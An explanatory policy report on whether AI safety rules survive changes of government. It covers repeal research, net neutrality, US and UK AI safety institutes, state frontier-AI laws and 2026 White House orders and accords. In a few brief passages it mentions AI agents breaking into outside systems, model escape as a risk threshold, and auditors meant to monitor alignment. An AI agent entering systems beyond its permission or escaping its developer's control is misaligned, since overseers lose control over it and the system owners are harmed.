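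This support doesn't extend to regulating platforms in general. In late 2025, 58 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a federal role in overseeing major platforms, according to Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation*.

Congress showed the same agreement on protecting children online. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act, introduced by Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including ones made with AI. Trump signed it the next month.

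The parties probably agreed in part because the main proposals didn't threaten either side's political speech. A time limit for a 14-year-old applies equally in Democratic and Republican families. The people asking for help were parents who had lost children, and they weren't clearly aligned with either party. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Republican Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologize to some of them, and Zuckerberg stood up and did so. Senators of both parties attacked him that day, so neither party had much reason to defend his company.

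Gay and transgender rights groups feared that Republican state attorneys general would use the Kids Online Safety Act against posts that helped young people understand their sexuality or gender. In February 2024 the sponsors changed the bill so that state attorneys general could not enforce its duty of care, and several of the groups dropped their opposition. This change kept the coalition together. Concern about who would enforce the rules also seems to have affected Democrats' views on restricting false information.

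Bills with support from both parties did not always become law. Musk, who had helped Trump win the election a month earlier, endorsed a revised version of the Kids Online Safety Act in December 2024, but House leaders did not bring the bill to a vote that year. Some Republicans still worried that it would lead to censorship. Federal judges have also struck down some state laws that required parental permission or restricted the feeds that platforms show to young people.

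Zuckerberg and Musk were prominent in both disputes, so a leader's reputation alone can't explain why only content moderation became a party issue. The subject of the rules mattered more. A law requiring labs to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon resembles child safety rules, while a law about what a chatbot may say on politics resembles content moderation. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans and found the strongest support for adjusting AI output to make it accurate and safe. People were more cautious about adjusting it to correct bias or promote a vision of a better society. Sacks's "woke AI" charge moved the argument over state safety laws toward those less popular goals, and a bill that combined safety testing with rules on political or social bias would make the charge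 easier to believe.

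## Whether partisan rules are repealed sooner

Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously and the Affordable Care Act with only Democratic votes. Political scientists have tested whether laws with support from both parties last longer, using records of laws, agencies and executive orders, some going back to 1877. They have good evidence that a rule is at greater risk once the party that opposed it takes power, but much less evidence that a party-line vote shortens a law's life, and some findings suggest the opposite.

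### When the other party takes over

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal domestic programs from 1971 to 2003 and found that a program was more likely to end as the party makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created it. Describing their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. That adds up to a 34 to 40 percent chance over the decade.

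*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) studied 426 federal agencies that began work between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 (59 percent) no longer existed. Lewis estimated what raised or lowered an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it would end in a given year if it had lasted until then. The estimates controlled for war, unemployment and several other influences.

An agency's hazard rate, or risk of being terminated, rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. Lewis found the largest increase, 236 percent, when one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress when the agency was created and the other party later controlled both. Agencies in this position were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

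Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers also tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had set up. Agencies that met their performance targets were no less likely to be closed than those that missed them.

Rules can survive the agency that made them. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining work to a new board. Lewis also assumed that each party is hostile to the agencies the other creates, and did not record how lawmakers had voted on them. The results therefore show how a change of government affects an agency's survival, but not whether winning the other party's votes at the start would have helped it last.

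### Do votes from both parties protect a law?

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examined how soon Congress amended significant laws. It found that Congress amended laws passed by diverse coalitions sooner than laws passed by strong, unified ones. A unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it against later change. A report on their follow-up project, reproduced on Grantome, adds that Congress also amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government.

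This challenges the view that an AI law needs both parties' agreement to last, but an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Supporters of AI safety probably wouldn't object if Congress soon toughened a modest testing law. Divided government is also different from a divided vote on the law itself. Maltzman and Shipan argue that later majorities find it easier to reopen a law that split Congress when it passed. On their account, the most durable law would be one passed when a single party controlled the whole government and many members of the other party voted for it.

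Outright repeal is rarer than amendment and harder to study because the government publishes no list of repeals. Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead therefore searched old newspapers and reference books for major repeals between 1877 and 2012 (LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, 2015). They also sorted every bill from a 60-year period into five types and found that repeal bills were the least likely to pass.

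Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* explains why repealing a law is harder than passing one. The sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win over doubtful members, but a repeal offers little except a return to the old policy. By the time a repeal is proposed, some companies or voters have usually come to depend on the law. The party that passed it will also resist repeal to protect its reputation, even when the law works badly.

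One party's control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress only weakly predicted repeal. It mattered more whether the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long absence. Republicans met both conditions after 1994, when they won both chambers for the first time in decades. They then repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare program and the Glass-Steagall restrictions on banks. The risk of repeal was highest in a law's first ten years and dropped sharply afterward.

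In August 2022, Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories and passed with the votes of 17 Republican senators and 24 Republican representatives. A week later he signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which contained the clean-energy tax credits and passed without any Republican votes. After the 2024 election, Ragusa thought both laws had a good chance of surviving, because both sent money to Republican districts. But a 2025 bill cut back the clean-energy credits and raised the tax credit for chip factories.

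Republicans later spared the CHIPS Act's tax credit, as one would expect if votes from both parties protect a law. But many Republicans value American chip factories because of the rivalry with China, which probably explains both why some voted for the act and why their party kept the credit. The votes may have been a sign that the law was safe rather than the cause of its safety. If so, winning a few Republican votes for an AI bill with unrelated favors would do little to protect it.

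Reforms that pass with overwhelming support can also be undone. Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) contrasts airline deregulation with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. The Senate first passed the airline bill by 83 to 9 and the tax bill by 97 to 3. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress closed the agency that had set fares and routes, so no agency was left to restore the old system, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around the freedom to set their own. The tax reform left Congress's power to grant tax breaks intact and gave few companies a reason to defend the new system. Within seven years, Congress had raised the top income tax rate from 28 to 39.6 percent. By the same reasoning, an AI testing law would be more likely to last once insurers, auditors and customers relied on the test results.

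### How often presidents revoke executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) analyzed executive orders from 1937 to 2013 and concluded that how long they lasted depended on both the later political climate and features of the order itself. *Executive Action that Lasts*, by Lowande and Poznansky, corrected errors in the data and reran the analysis. Most of the political effects could come out positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which other factors the analysis included. The effect of disagreement between the president who signed an order and a later president held up best. One problem with the original data was that about 23 percent of the revocations came from a single 1986 order, in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 others that the White House called obsolete or inactive.

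Lowande and Poznansky then applied a simpler method to orders issued up to 2020 and found that an order had, on average, an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. A successor from the other party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points. Most orders therefore survive even a hostile president, but most are too minor for such a president to care about, and prominent orders are more likely to be revoked. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including an order on AI.

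Some executive orders have effects that a later president can't reverse. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment, such as tracked armored vehicles, from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the military had already scrapped much of the equipment. Lowande and Poznansky found that later presidents had revoked 21 percent of orders with hard-to-reverse effects and 30 percent of the rest. If an order made the government publish its past tests of AI models, nobody could make the results secret again. But an order that required labs to report every new test would lose most of its effect on the day a president revoked it.

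An order can also last because it strengthens its supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a mathematical model of the presidency in which a sympathetic president acts alone to help a weak group, and the group then grows strong enough to soften opposition to the policy. Advocates of AI safety might hope for this if Congress won't act, but the model shows only that it can happen and doesn't estimate how often.

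### Legal form against party conflict

*Public Health Policies Have a Shelf Life* (2026), from the Arizona public health group AzPHA, judges how long the Trump administration's health decisions will last by whether they changed a statute, an agency rule or only an executive order. The table adds two other forms of policy that matter for AI.

| Form | Who can end it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
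| **Voluntary pledge** | The company | Bad publicity |
| **Executive order** | The president, alone | Effects that nobody can reverse |
| **Agency rule** | The agency, a court or Congress | A new round of public comment, and reasons that satisfy a judge |
| **Federal statute** | Congress and the president, or a court | Usually 60 votes in the Senate |
| **State law** | The state's own government, Congress through preemption, or a court | Opponents must win power in the state or in Washington |

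In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute had a hazard rate about 0.48 times that of agencies created by executive action. The rate was about 1.67 times as high when the president was from the other party than the one that created the agency. An agency created by statute was therefore somewhat safer under an opposing president than an agency created by executive action was while its own party still held the White House, with a rate about 0.8 times as high (0.48 × 1.67).

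Legal form may not explain the whole difference, because a policy with broad support is more likely to become a statute. The comparison is also about agencies rather than safety rules. Still, it suggests that sponsors who worry about a change of government should care at least as much about getting a statute as about ending the policy's association with a party.

A statute normally needs some of the other party's votes in the Senate, but an executive order doesn't. Party conflict therefore shortens the life of rules indirectly, by leaving a president with only weaker options such as executive orders.

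### The Congressional Review Act

Ordinarily, an agency that wants to withdraw a rule has to propose the change, take public comments and defend its reasons in court, which can take years. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way:

1. The agency sends each new rule to Congress.
2. For about 60 working days, Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval. Opponents can't filibuster it, so a simple majority in the Senate is enough.
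3. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is void. The agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

Presidents normally veto resolutions against their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters mainly after a new president takes office. When an agency finishes a rule late in a session of Congress, the next session gets a new period to reject it. In an election year, this usually lets the new Congress and president reject rules finished from about August onward.

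Congress and the president used the Congressional Review Act to repeal one rule in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and 16 in the first half of 2025. All 36 repeals came within a year and a half of a change of party in the White House. The rules all had the same legal form, so differences in form can't explain why the repeals cluster after a change of party.

The date of a rule can therefore matter more than its party label. If a federal agency finished an AI testing rule in October 2028, a hostile Congress and president could void it within weeks of taking office. They would have to use the slow procedure to repeal an identical rule from early 2027.

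Even these limits work only if the majority chooses to follow them. In 2025, Senate Republicans used the act against California's car emission standards even though the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that it didn't apply.

### Net neutrality, 2015 to 2025

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides whether to require it. The FCC has five members, no more than three from one party, and the president's party usually gains a majority.

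| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | The FCC adopts net neutrality rules under Obama | 3–2, by party |
| December 2017 | The FCC repeals them under Trump | 3–2, by party |
| May 2018 | The Senate votes to cancel the repeal, but the House doesn't act | 52–47 |
| April 2024 | The FCC restores the rules under Biden | 3–2, by party |
| January 2025 | A federal appeals court strikes them down | 3–0 |

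In 2018, the Senate voted under the Congressional Review Act to overturn a decision to remove rules, which was an unusual use of the Act. Three Republicans joined the Democrats, but Trump would probably have vetoed the resolution even if the House had passed it.

Voters were less divided by party than the commissioners. In a December 2017 University of Maryland survey that presented arguments from both sides, about three-quarters of Republicans opposed the repeal. Few of them were likely to choose a president based on internet regulation, so Republican commissioners could ignore them with little political risk. Similar agreement among voters may protect AI safeguards no better if a commission that splits by party makes the decision.

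Party turnover explains the repeal in 2017, but not the rules' final defeat on January 2, 2025, while Biden was still president. The FCC's power over internet providers depended on how it classified their service under a 1934 law, a question Congress had never clearly settled. Courts had long deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and an appeals court upheld the 2015 rules in 2016. The Supreme Court ended this deference in June 2024. An appeals court then interpreted the law for itself and concluded that the FCC lacked the power to impose the rules. A clear statute would have protected the rules from both the new commissioners and the judges.

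Biden's FCC took more than three years to restore the net neutrality rules, mainly because the Senate left it with two members from each party until September 2023. An earlier FCC majority opposed to the rules had taken less than 11 months to repeal them.

California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. Trump's Justice Department sued to block it, Biden's dropped the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022. It was still in force when the federal rules ended. Democrats dominated the legislature that passed it, but the law lasted because Republicans never won control of the state and Congress never overrode it.

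### A simple model of survival

A rule's survival depends on both its legal form and party conflict. Let *t* be the chance that the presidency changes party at an election, and *r* the chance that the new government then undoes the rule. The rule's chance of surviving one election is 1 − *t* × *r*, and its chance of surviving *n* elections is (1 − *t* × *r*)ⁿ.

Suppose *t* is 0.5 and the rule has to survive the elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. The values of *r* below are illustrative, not estimates.

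| Rule | *r* | Chance of surviving three elections |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order that one party opposes | 0.8 | 22% |
| Executive order that both parties tolerate | 0.6 | 34% |
| Statute that one party opposes | 0.2 | 73% |
| Statute that both parties tolerate | 0.1 | 86% |

With these inputs, a disputed rule is 51 percentage points more likely to survive as a statute than as an order, while winning over the other party adds only 12 or 13 points. Someone who thinks party conflict matters more can choose values of *r* that reverse this result, but would have to explain why so many disputed statutes survive.

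The value of *t* is slightly below the historical rate. The presidency changed party in 11 of the 19 elections from 1952 to 2024, or 58 percent. At that rate, the disputed order's chance of surviving falls to about 15 percent, but the statute both parties tolerate still has a chance of about 84 percent. For a state law, *t* would have to be based on the state's own elections, and the chance of federal preemption would need to be estimated separately.

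The formula also counts every change of party as a threat to a rule, although a second change would return the rule's supporters to power. If only changes that put opponents in power count, the disputed order's chance of survival rises from 22 to 28 percent, and the most widely accepted statute's rises from 86 to 90 percent. Repealed rules can also be restored, which further complicates the estimates. Net neutrality was repealed after one change of party and restored after the next.

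Other omissions matter more. The value of *r* should fall as a rule ages, since programs and laws are most vulnerable in their first decade. It should also depend on whether the new president's party controls Congress. Courts can strike down a rule without a change of government, and the party that made it may drop it.

The formula also leaves out rules that remain law but go unenforced. Suppose that after each change of party, the statute that both parties tolerate has a 10 percent chance of being repealed and another 30 percent chance of being kept but no longer enforced. Its chance of remaining law and being enforced through three elections is then (1 − 0.5 × 0.4)³, or about 51 percent, compared with 86 percent if only repeal is counted.

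Even a law with strong support from both parties can go unenforced. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The House had passed an earlier version by 352 to 65, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. Three days later Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He repeatedly extended the pause, for a total of about a year, while his administration negotiated a sale. Congress never repealed the law, and TikTok kept operating.

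## What has happened to AI safety rules when governments changed

Federal AI policy has been through one change of party, in January 2025. It then consisted of an executive order, an institute the Commerce Department had set up without a dedicated statute, and company pledges. Trump could have ended federal support for all three without Congress. He revoked the order within hours but kept the institute, and in 2026 his administration brought back parts of the order in voluntary form.

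### Biden's 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for frontier labs relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time, had to tell the government about its plans, its protections against theft of the model and the results of its safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

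According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in a document titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order.

The reporting requirement ended, and no federal rule has replaced it. Agencies had already carried out other parts of Biden's order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) stated that they had completed every task due within 270 days. In April 2025, Trump's budget office rewrote Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI but kept chief AI officers, public lists of how agencies use AI, and minimum safeguards for high-risk uses.

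Lab leaders' politics can't explain why Trump revoked the order, because he promised to do so at a rally in Iowa in December 2023. The Republican platform committee repeated the promise on July 8, 2024, five days before Musk endorsed Trump. Altman and Zuckerberg moved toward Trump after that. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 even though Musk, the lab leader closest to him at the time, had supported California's SB 1047 five months earlier.

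### The American and British institutes

In November 2023 the Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release.

Britain founded its own AI Safety Institute the same month, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. Both institutes then came under a new governing party, as Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain and Republicans replaced Democrats in the United States.

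| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| **Founding party** | Democrats | Conservatives |
| **Change of government** | January 2025, to the Republicans | July 2024, to Labour |
| **New name** | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 |

In Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and attacked "censorship and regulations" that he said had been imposed in the name of national security. The institute's work changed less than his language suggested. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center would keep evaluating AI systems and developing best practices. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation,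 which lobbies for safety rules, described the center as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" and credited support from both parties and from industry.

More companies have taken part in testing under Trump. By June 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also submitted models to the center, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But the tests are voluntary, and the center can't stop a release.

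The center's purpose has shifted too. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also includes studying foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulations that the government considers burdensome to American companies. The center got its latest name after a September 2026 order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

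In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the center to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He called the center's staff a trusted resource for American companies and asked the White House to let the center publish its research where possible. The center has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so any ban was either partial or brief. Buyers of American models still have less information if the government publishes only its findings about Chinese ones.

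The British institute changed in much the same way. When Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, he said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its technical experts and its voluntary access to the labs' models, and it has worked with its American counterpart.

Both governments dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other, although one country had moved left and the other right, so the parties' ideologies don't explain the shared change. Labour made its change seven months after it took office but less than four weeks after Trump did. Three days before Labour's change, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The timing suggests that Labour was adjusting to the new US administration, though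 Kyle presented the new name as a clearer description of the institute's work.

Musk's involvement in British politics is a rough test of whether a partisan lab leader can damage an AI safety institution. He attended Sunak's AI safety summit in November 2023, then joined him on stage for a friendly interview. In January 2025 he spent weeks attacking Labour's prime minister, Keir Starmer, online. Labour had strong partisan reasons to resent Musk, but it kept the institute that Sunak had founded.

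Labour has been less successful with legislation. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A rule can therefore stall even when no opposing party repeals it and no super PAC fights it.

### Trump's order against state laws

In December 2025, five months after the Senate had refused to ban state AI laws, Trump tried to limit them by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules but spare those on child safety. The White House published its proposal, the National Policy Framework for AI (2026),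 in March, but Congress has not enacted it.

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws, and House Republicans voted in May for a ten-year ban on such laws. Company lobbying may have helped put the idea on the party's agenda, but the Brockmans' $25 million donation to MAGA Inc. came in September, too late to have done so.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge, and its main arguments have weaknesses:

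- **Interstate commerce.** The Constitution limits how far one state may burden trade with the others. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.
- **Existing federal law.** Federal statutes override conflicting state laws, but none yet sets general safety rules for frontier models.
- **Free speech.** In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Musk's X had brought the case. A lab could argue that a law can't force it to publish its views on catastrophic risk either, although a description of its own safety tests is closer to an ordinary product disclosure.

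### The California, New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Developers don't need the state's permission under the law to release a model.

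New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, who have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article from The Paypers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties. From 2028 it will also require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, making it the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could show when a company publishes a good safety plan but doesn't follow it.

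None of these laws has yet faced a change of party in its own state, but New York weakened the penalties in its RAISE Act without one. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, and she signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Democrats also controlled the legislature, so the industry's influence best explains the cuts.

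The threat of preemption also comes from supporters of safety rules. In October 2026 Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, sent a few congressional offices a draft federal bill that would override it. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

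The draft would add mandatory outside evaluation, which SB 53 lacks. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Safety advocates also thought it was weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds. The company was proposing to preempt state rules on frontier AI a year after Sacks accused it of using Democratic states to impose its agenda.

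California has also passed laws that could support later rules. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Republican states can be strict too. The same month, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

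### The lobbying over the June 2026 order

Sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed one that brought back the idea of testing models before release. The immediate reason was Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed officials. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met major banks to discuss the model.

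The order Trump signed on June 2 was much milder than an early draft, according to the letter by Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal. The table follows 李's summary of it.

| Version | Terms | Reported objections |
|---|---|---|
| Draft from the Office of the National Cyber Director, May | Mandatory 60-day government evaluation, then 75 days with a limited set of users. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks | Executives of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |
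| Revised draft | Voluntary testing of fewer models, with a 90-day window | Musk and Zuckerberg |
| Signed order, June 2 | Voluntary testing, with a window of up to 30 days | |

Bessent gave a different account to the Senate Finance Committee the day after the signing. He said the only change from a previous draft was a shorter deadline for setting up a clearinghouse, an office where companies and agencies would share information about software flaws. The deadline had been cut from 90 days to 30. Democrat Mark Warner replied that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

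The two accounts may refer partly to different drafts and different deadlines. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a 30-day deadline for the clearinghouse and a 30-day limit on the government's early access to models. Both could have started at 90 days. But it is hard to believe nothing else changed. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it that day because he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Mitchell wrote for the conservative Daily Signal, which had no obvious reason to help Warren's case.

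The senators therefore have a fairly strong case that industry influenced the administration, although it rests on the order of events and on unnamed sources. Warren and Blumenthal asked the administration for its drafts, its records of meetings with the companies, and a 31-question survey that officials had reportedly sent to industry. Those documents would show which changes the companies requested and whether officials had other reasons for making them.

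The lobbying didn't follow party lines. Executives from Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies and from Anthropic all wanted a lighter process, although Musk and Zuckerberg had good access to Trump and Anthropic was suing his administration over the Pentagon's designation. A mandatory 60-day review followed by 75 days of restricted use would have delayed every lab's wide releases by at least four months. Commercial interest explains their objections better than party loyalty.

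Some of Biden's approach still survived in the signed order:

| | Biden, 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| **What labs do** | Report their plans, security measures and test results | Offer access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| **Legal force** | Mandatory | Voluntary |
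| **Main risks covered** | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

Trump's version lets the government test the model itself before others use it, which Biden's reporting rule did not. But a lab can decline, and the National Security Agency sets the standard rather than the public. The Congressional Research Service describes a move from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, toward AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

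Politicians' reactions crossed party lines too. Warner welcomed testing before release and pointed out that Biden's order had proposed it first. Republican Josh Hawley supported Trump's order but wanted to "go farther" with a mandatory program that he and Blumenthal had proposed, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Humans First, a conservative group, had urged Trump to require government approval of dangerous models (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*). This is the clearest case of one party adopting the other's rule, because Trump had campaigned against Biden's order and then adopted part of it once a particular model frightened his officials.

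Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Five Democratic senators objected in a letter on August 3, writing that opaque, case-by-case restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, and asked for a framework set in law (Senator Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They supported testing but wanted companies to know the standards and be able to appeal.

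Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary testing framework. It was still unreleased on October 6, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Groups from left and right had jointly written to the administration about releasing it, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes regulation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily defend a secret framework, because they couldn't tell if a later administration quietly weakened it.

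### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, after the labs had called for a slowdown and AI agents had broken into outside systems in a series of incidents. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

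The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the White House announced the following dates (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
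| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company can meet these dates and still learn little about its models. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could hire an auditor on December 31, withhold its most important test results for a year and remain on schedule. The controls are meant to monitor models' "alignment" and stop the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They brought loss of control, a serious danger largely missing from the June order, back into federal policy.

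Five of the accord's six signatories (Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia) had already made voluntary safety pledges to Biden in 2023. Only Musk's company had not. The 2023 pledges included outside security testing before release, so independent scrutiny isn't a new idea. These five companies have now made safety promises to presidents of both parties. Whether they make such promises seems to depend less on who governs than on whether the president asks for something they can accept.

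According to Warren and Blumenthal's letter, Zuckerberg was central to shaping the accord, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped recruit other companies. That fits the view that leaders with access to Trump kept the rules light. But Amodei, whose company had wanted stronger laws, also signed. The accord gave him and other advocates more than Trump had offered two weeks earlier, when he called the danger a hoax. Public alarm about the break-ins probably helped persuade Trump to negotiate and the companies to sign.

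The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could give the pledges some force. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, which can include breaking a public promise about a product. Lau and colleagues report that the commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October over AI security incidents and their safeguards. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord. But the FTC's leaders would decide whether to sue over a missed audit, and the next president could replace them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

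### What the new Congress can change

The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed expire that day, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's narrower testing bill. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier, on January 1.

Democrats will be able to do several things without Trump's signature. Their committees can subpoena the drafts and correspondence behind the June order, call lab leaders to testify, and ask the accord's signatories what their auditors found. The Senate can reject nominees to run the agencies involved. Either chamber can also block a bill that overrides state AI laws, though this would not protect SB 53 from the Justice Department's lawsuits.

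Congress can't repeal Trump's executive orders by resolution. To make the June order's testing mandatory, it would have to pass a statute that Trump signs, or override his veto. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Hawley has already cosponsored a mandatory testing bill, and Thune's bill would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Two more Republicans would be enough for a bill that both men accepted, but Basu thought any meaningful regulation would still face Trump's veto.

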